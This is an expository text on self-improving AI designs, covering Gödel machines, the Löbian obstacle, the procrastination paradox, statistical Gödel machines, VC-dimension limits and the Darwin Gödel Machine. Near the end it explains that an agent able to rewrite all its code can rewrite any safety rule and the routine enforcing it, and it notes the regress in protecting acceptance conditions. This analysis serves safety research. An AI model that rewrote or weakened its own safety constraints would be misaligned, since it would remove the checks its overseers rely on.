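Schmidhuber's searcher runs programs that write proofs, rather than going through all proofs in order of length as Hutter's algorithms do, because a short program can sometimes write a long proof. It divides time among these programs as Levin search does. The programs can extend a proof only with an axiom, a rule of inference or a time-stamped reading of the machine's memory, so they can't produce an invalid proof. The readings let the machine use its observations in proofs. They also let it prove what a piece of code prints by running the code and reading the result, which is sometimes the fastest way.

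The searcher looks for a proof of a target theorem about some proposed new code, which Schmidhuber calls *switchprog*. In simplified notation, the theorem is

$$u(\text{run switchprog at time } t_1) > u(\text{keep the present software at time } t_1).$$

The time $t_1$ must be in the future because checking and switching take time. Once the searcher finds a proof, a checking routine confirms that enough time remains, sets a "switch bit" to 1, waits until $t_1$ has passed and transfers control to switchprog. The new code may then overwrite everything except a few hardware-controlled variables, such as the clock.

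The proof doesn't have to establish either utility exactly. If a rewrite takes a few seconds and doubles the speed of a routine that will run for years, the machine may be able to prove that the rewrite is worthwhile without calculating the reward. A machine with a life of 100 years might prove that it should spend ten of them building faster hardware. If the best the machine can do is press one lever forever, it might delete its proof searcher. It can change its utility function, but only if the change is better according to the old one.

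### What the optimality theorem guarantees

By Schmidhuber's global optimality theorem, if the axioms are consistent and the machine has proved a target theorem, then running the new code has higher utility than waiting for the proof searcher to produce an alternative. This is because keeping the present software means keeping its proof searcher, so the right-hand side of the target theorem already includes every rewrite the machine would make later if it waited.

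Suppose a machine has 1,000 steps left and earns 1 per step. It has just found a program that earns 2 per step but has no proof searcher. If it kept searching for another 200 steps, it would find a program that earns 3 per step. Switching now would earn 2,000, while waiting would earn $200+2{,}400=2{,}600$, so the target theorem is false. If the 2-per-step program also contained the proof searcher, and found the better program just as quickly, switching now would earn $400+2{,}400=2{,}800$ and the target theorem would be true. Schmidhuber therefore doesn't need a separate theory of how the machine improves its way of improving itself, because the utility of a rewrite includes its effect on later rewrites.

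"Globally optimal" is a strong name for this result, because the theorem compares the new code only with what the present software would otherwise do, and not with better programs that the searcher would never reach. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the machine will make a good rewrite when one exists. In the example, the machine gains nothing from the program worth 2,800 unless it can prove the inequality in time. Schmidhuber accepts that the machine has to ignore improvements it can't prove, and he notes that every target theorem is unprovable for some environments and utility functions.

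The theorem assumes that the axioms are consistent, but they also have to be true. An axiom stating that a lever gives a reward, when the lever in fact gives a shock, can be consistent with all the others. The machine may then prove that it should press the lever.

A Gödel machine can satisfy the theorem and still be far from bounded-optimal. Bounded optimality compares a program's performance, measured from the start, with that of every other program the hardware can run. A Gödel machine that never finds a proof never rewrites itself, so the theorem holds trivially, but the search still takes time from the problem solver. A mail sorter that spent half its time on proofs would run its networks at half speed. Unless it found a useful rewrite early enough, it would probably score lower than the same sorter without the search.

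Bounded optimality doesn't count the designer's effort in finding the best program, whereas a Gödel machine searches while it runs, and its utility reflects the resources this uses. It also differs in this way from AIXItl, because the theorems about AIXItl ignore its enormous set-up time as a constant. Schmidhuber considers a Gödel machine that starts with AIXItl as its problem solver in a world where pressing a lever brings the maximum reward. With suitable axioms, a short proof shows that the machine should abandon the set-up phase and press the lever. But the initial proof searcher has the large constant factors of Levin search, and the machine can reduce them only after finding its first useful proof.

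### A prior among the axioms

The expected reward in the target theorem depends on the environment axioms. Schmidhuber allows many kinds, such as axioms stating that the environment follows some computable probability distribution, that it is a program drawn from the speed prior, or that its behaviour is completely known. In one of his examples, a robot that needs a litre of fuel an hour searches for hidden depots, and its axioms include the speed prior.

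Suppose the machine loses 10 units of reward by going to a lever and gains 100 if the lever works. If the axioms allow the lever to work or fail but give no probabilities, the machine can't prove that going is worthwhile on average. If they give a probability of 0.2 that the lever works, the expected gain is $20-10=10$, and the machine can prove that it should go. With a probability of 0.05, the expected result is a loss of 5.

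In bounded optimality, the designer can use the universal prior to score a program without the program needing to represent it. A Gödel machine would use the prior as a premise in its own proofs. Its axioms could define the prior without giving a way to compute it, since a finite proof can refer to an incomputable quantity. Such proofs might still be too long for the machine to find.

A proof does not protect an agent from a bad prior. A Gödel machine whose axioms include the dogmatic prior described earlier could prove that it should never leave the prescribed path. It can replace its axioms only if it proves from the current axioms that the replacement is worthwhile.

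### Löb's theorem and trust in a successor

A useful rewrite would usually keep some kind of proof searcher. The new version would then act on proofs that the old version has never seen, so the old version has to establish in advance that acting on them is safe. *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) shows why this is difficult. As in Orseau and Ring's model, future versions of the agent are part of the environment, but here each version makes one observation and takes one action.

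Such an agent has a default action and an untrusted routine, the suggester, which may propose another action along with a proof. The agent takes the proposed action if the proof shows, in a formal system $T$, that its expected utility is at least the default's. Otherwise it takes the default. If everything $T$ proves is true, the agent never does worse than its default in expectation.

Suppose the proposed action is to build a successor with the same design. The agent needs a proof that the successor will do at least as well as the default, and the argument looks easy.

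1. The successor will take either the default action or one that $T$ proves to be at least as good.
2. Whatever $T$ proves is true.
3. The successor will therefore do at least as well as the default.

Step 2 is the problem, because the agent has to prove it inside $T$. In 1955 the logician Martin Löb proved that if $T$ proves "if $T$ proves $P$, then $P$", then $T$ already proves $P$. So $T$ can't prove that its own proofs of a statement are reliable unless it can already prove the statement.

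The proof uses a sentence $L$ that means "if $T$ proves $L$, then $P$".

1. If $T$ proves $L$, it can also prove that it does so, by checking the proof. Combining these two results, $T$ proves $P$.
2. $T$ can carry out this reasoning too, so it proves "if $T$ proves $L$, then $T$ proves $P$".
3. By assumption, $T$ proves "if $T$ proves $P$, then $P$". It therefore proves "if $T$ proves $L$, then $P$", which is $L$.
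4. Since $T$ proves $L$, it proves $P$ by step 1.

If $P$ is a contradiction such as $0=1$, Löb's theorem becomes Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, under which no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency. If the agent could prove that all of $T$'s theorems about actions were true, $T$ would prove every statement of the form "this action is at least as good as the default", however bad the action. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described this problem in 2013 and called it the Löbian obstacle.

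An agent can avoid the obstacle if it can predict exactly what its successor will do, because it can then check that action directly. But a successor with more time or better data is useful mainly when the agent can't predict its actions.

Fallenstein and Soares argue that Gödel machines face the same obstacle. A Gödel machine can't prove that a successor with the same proof system is consistent, and it can't prove this about its own future self either. As far as it can prove, its present software might be inconsistent, accept an invalid argument and happen to choose the best possible action. They conclude that the machine can't prove that any rewrite is strictly better than its default, which they take to be carrying on as a Gödel machine.

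This conclusion seems too strong for Schmidhuber's lever example. If pressing the lever brings the maximum reward at every step, and the present software is certain to lose at least one step, then pressing the lever at once is strictly better, even if that software makes perfect choices afterwards. The new code also doesn't need to prove anything. But the obstacle is serious for the rewrites that matter most to a self-improving agent, in which the successor still makes decisions by proof.

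### The procrastination paradox

Adding step 2 to the axioms, so that the agent assumes that whatever its own system proves is true, would make the agent approve its successors too easily.

In Fallenstein and Soares's example, an agent wants someone to press a button and doesn't care when. At each step it can press the button or leave its code unchanged and face the same choice again. It reasons that if it waits, at the next step it will either press the button or have a proof that the button will get pressed later. Either way the button gets pressed, so the agent concludes that it is fine to wait. It reasons the same way at every step, so it never presses the button.

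A system that assumes the truth of its own theorems is inconsistent by Löb's theorem, so it isn't surprising that it leads to a bad decision. But the informal argument sounds reasonable and requires only that the agent trust its successor's reasoning. Fallenstein and Soares note that versions of the paradox affect two attempts to get around the Löbian obstacle, including one that replaces proofs with probabilities. They admit that formal logic is a poor tool for reasoning about the physical world, but they think a self-improving agent would probably use it to check the code of its future versions.

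The agent can't complete the argument for waiting if it uses ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, so it presses the button if that is its default. Because it can't trust a successor, it avoids the paradox here, but it also can't make many harmless rewrites.

### Partial remedies

One remedy uses a weaker proof system for each successor. Let $T_0$ be ZFC, and let each $T_{n+1}$ be $T_n$ with the added assumption that everything $T_n$ proves is true. An agent that uses $T_7$ can approve a successor that uses $T_6$, which can approve one that uses $T_5$, and so on. This avoids Löb's theorem because no system has to prove its own reliability, but after seven rewrites the agent reaches $T_0$ and can't approve another successor this way.

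Fallenstein published a more promising remedy in 2013. It uses an infinite sequence of systems in which each can rely on the next, so the agent can keep approving successors indefinitely. However, each system relies on the next only for statements that a program could check one time step at a time, such as "for every $t$, the agent has not destroyed the world by time $t$".

Fallenstein and Soares show that statements about discounted reward can take this form. With a discount factor of 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, everything after the first 100 steps adds at most about 0.0003 to the total, so the agent can replace a claim about an infinite future with a series of claims about finite periods. "The button will eventually get pressed" doesn't have this form, because no finite period without a press would refute it. The agent therefore can't use the remedy to justify putting off pressing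 the button forever.

Fallenstein and Soares still consider finding a fully satisfactory solution an open problem. Even a complete solution would only let an agent use the proofs it can find, and nobody has a practical way to prove that a change to a complicated learning program will help.

### Statistical Gödel machines

An agent can also judge a rewrite by testing it. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) requires evidence that a candidate has a higher expected score than the current version on a fixed range of test cases. The method freezes the candidate's code, runs both versions on fresh cases, and installs the candidate only if it passes a statistical test.

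An agent that tests many candidates will eventually accept a bad one by luck. If it tests 40 worthless candidates independently, each with a 5 per cent chance of passing, the probability that at least one gets through is about 87 per cent. Wu and colleagues instead set a total error budget $\delta$ for the agent's whole life. The $k$-th test may accept a candidate that is no improvement with probability at most $\alpha_k$, and the $\alpha_k$ may add up to no more than $\delta$. Then

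$$\Pr(\text{the agent ever accepts a change that is no improvement})\le\sum_k\alpha_k\le\delta.$$

With $\delta=0.05$, one suitable choice is $\alpha_k=\delta/(k(k+1))$, which allows 2.5 per cent for the first test, 0.83 per cent for the second and 0.42 per cent for the third. The guarantee holds even if earlier results influence which candidates the agent proposes, as long as each test remains valid given everything that came before. If the objective is fixed, the agent's true score has at least a 95 per cent chance of never falling.

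The stricter tests need more data. If scores lie between 0 and 1, about 236,000 paired comparisons are enough for the first test to detect an improvement of 0.01 with 90 per cent probability, and about 368,000 are enough for the tenth, according to one of the paper's formulas. A more efficient test might need fewer. Wu and colleagues also prove that the agent will accept only finitely many changes if the evidence from each test is limited in a precise sense.

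Their simulations had mixed results. In one, a program could change its numerical integration settings over 40 rounds. With only a quick screening test, it accepted at least one useless or harmful change in 76.5 per cent of 2,000 runs. With the full procedure, it accepted none and ended with slightly better settings, but it used about nine times as many comparisons. An ordinary 5 per cent test for each candidate also made no errors and took less computation.

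In four other simulations, the lifetime budget cut the share of runs with an error from 3–4 per cent to at most 0.2 per cent. Nearly all the avoided errors were changes with no effect, and the final scores were lower because the stricter tests rejected more of the useful changes. These results support the error guarantee but don't show that a lifetime budget makes an agent perform better.

A 2026 revision of the paper adds a run with a real learning program, an image classifier. The system first tested a version trained further at a lower learning rate. On 25,000 paired draws, the new version alone was right 3,941 times and the old version alone 954 times, so the system installed the new version. Accuracy on separate images rose from 65.4 to 77.4 per cent. The next candidate had looked better during development, but it won 401 of the draws on which the two versions differed and lost 405,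 so the system rejected it. Wu and colleagues stress that one run with two tests can't measure a long-term error rate. They also no longer count some positive results from earlier experiments as certified improvements.

A statistical Gödel machine can't rewrite the tests, the test data or the record of the error budget. Unlike the original Gödel machine, it therefore can't change every part of its software, but it also doesn't need to prove that a new version of the tests is reliable.

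### How much an agent may change

An agent can also rewrite itself into something that no longer learns reliably, even if each change improves its results on the data so far. *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) studies agents that learn to classify examples and can change the set of rules they consider. The paper measures a set's flexibility by its VC dimension, the largest number of examples that the rules can label in every possible way.

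Suppose an agent uses a polynomial to sort points on a line into two classes, and may raise the polynomial's degree whenever this improves the fit. A polynomial of degree 99 can match any labelling of 100 points, including a random one, so a perfect fit at that degree gives no reason to expect correct labels for new points.

Wang and colleagues consider the set of all rules the agent could ever reach by changing itself. They prove that a single amount of data can be enough for every possible distribution of examples if and only if this set has a finite VC dimension. Limiting the VC dimension of each version separately isn't enough, because versions that contain just one rule each have a VC dimension of zero but together could include every possible rule.

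This limit applies to guarantees that hold with the same amount of data in every case. Solomonoff's loss bound holds even though the computable hypotheses together have unlimited flexibility, but the bound grows with the complexity of the true source, so no single amount of data is enough for all sources. An agent that gives less weight to more complex new rules may therefore be able to learn without a fixed cap, though with a weaker guarantee.

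Wang and colleagues propose two conditions for accepting a change. The new rules must belong to a fixed set whose VC dimension is at most $K$, and the error on separate validation data must fall by at least $2\varepsilon+\tau$, where $\varepsilon$ is the largest likely difference between measured and true error. Each version's measured error can be off by $\varepsilon$, so the true error falls by at least $\tau$. If the error starts at 30 per cent and can't go below 10, a $\tau$ of one percentage point allows at most 20 changes.

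The agent again needs a large amount of data. Ignoring constant factors, $\varepsilon$ is about 0.1 for $K=100$ and 10,000 validation examples, so the agent would reject any improvement of less than 20 percentage points. With a million examples, the threshold would be about 2 percentage points plus $\tau$.

The agent must not be able to weaken these conditions. Wang and colleagues point out that protecting them leads to a regress, because any rule for changing the conditions also needs protection. They suggest keeping the conditions fixed, enforcing them from outside, or requiring every change to preserve the cap, but they don't claim to have solved the problem.

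### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The Darwin Gödel Machine (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) relies on tests and has no formal guarantee. It starts with a simple coding agent, a program that uses a language model to write and edit software. The agent is partly ordinary code, so it can edit that part of itself.

1. The system picks an agent from an archive, favouring those that score well and have few descendants.
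2. This agent examines records of its own test results, proposes a new feature and adds it to a copy of its code.
3. The system tests the new agent on programming tasks.
4. If the new agent runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive.

A new agent doesn't have to be better than its parent, since a change that doesn't help at first may lead to a useful one later. The best score rose from 20 to 50 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked subset of a programming benchmark, and from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent on a second benchmark, Polyglot. The features the agents acquired included better editing tools and better ways to handle long inputs. Versions of the system without self-modification or without the archive did worse.

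SWE-bench Verified has since turned out to be flawed, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that language models have probably seen SWE-bench in training. Both problems make the final score of 50 per cent hard to interpret. The increase in score is better evidence, because the first and last agents used the same language model and faced equally flawed tests.

Choosing the best of many agents also inflates the score. If 80 equally good agents each had an even chance of solving each of 100 tasks, and their results were independent, the best would solve about 62. Luck of this size could explain part of a rise from 20 to 50 per cent, but not all of it.

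The Darwin Gödel Machine rewrites some of its parts, but not its language model or its rules for choosing parents and maintaining the archive. Zhang and colleagues also assume that an agent that gets better at programming tasks gets better at improving itself. This is plausible, because improving itself is a programming task, but a benchmark score measures an agent's ability to improve itself only indirectly.

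### A claimed equivalence with Gödel machines

Later systems are designed to correct some of these weaknesses. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, July 2026) describes two of them. The Huxley Gödel Machine rates an agent partly by how well its descendants are likely to do, and the Red Queen Gödel Machine, also from 2026, develops the tests along with the agents. The paper's own contribution is more theoretical. It describes a self-improving program capable of introspection and proves that this program is equivalent to a Gödel machine and has the same optimality guarantee.

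The construction is based on a theorem Stephen Kleene published in 1938, which implies that a program can obtain and use its own complete source code. The introspective program simulates its own code for a limited number of steps. An evaluator then assesses the result, and a modifier produces the next version.

To prove the equivalence, Zhang and colleagues replace the evaluator with a routine that accepts only valid proofs of Schmidhuber's target theorem. They replace the modifier with a proof searcher like his and add his axioms and utility function. The resulting program starts with the same code as a Gödel machine, makes the same rewrites and behaves the same way between them. The result is correct but unsurprising, since the replacements supply everything distinctive about a Gödel machine. The program also shares the Gödel machine's difficulty in trusting its successors.

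The proof of the equivalence doesn't cover actual language models. Zhang and colleagues find only "quasi-introspection" in current models and no evidence that any has complete access to its own workings.

They also prove that no program can decide, for every possible successor, whether that successor reaches a given level of performance. The question is decidable for an agent with a finite life and a fixed time limit, because the agent could in principle run every candidate on every possible history, but the computation would usually be impossibly long. Schmidhuber had made a similar point about machines with limited lifetimes.

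They also show that an agent able to rewrite all of its code can rewrite any safety rule in that code, along with the routine that enforces the rule. Only something the agent cannot modify can enforce the rule permanently.

### What tests leave out

A target theorem compares two futures, including every later rewrite, while a test compares current scores on a set of tasks. Suppose a change makes a coding agent slightly better at the tasks but unable to edit part of its own code. The agent could pass a statistical test and still lose far more from missed improvements later than it gained on the tasks. A valid proof of the target theorem from true axioms would rule this out. The Darwin Gödel Machine checks only that its agents can still edit code at all.

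Tests also often miss rare failures. If a new version fails disastrously in one case in a million, 25,000 random tests have a 97.5 per cent chance of missing the problem. A proof covers every case that the axioms allow. It can also rule out a dangerous program without running it, whereas testing requires running the program somewhere, and a simulation may differ from the real environment. Schmidhuber adds that if the goal is to maximise reward over a lifetime, fully testing one program would take the whole lifetime.

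A proof about the real world is only as reliable as its axioms about the environment, and choosing a prior for those axioms is as open to dispute as choosing a benchmark. Tests can also find improvements that nobody knows how to prove, and they let an agent judge its successor by its results without having to show that the successor's proof system is sound.

Bounded optimality scores programs by an average over environments, so a designer can compare two versions by sampling environments from the reference prior and applying a statistical test. Sampling more environments would make the comparison more precise, but a rare failure would still barely lower the score.
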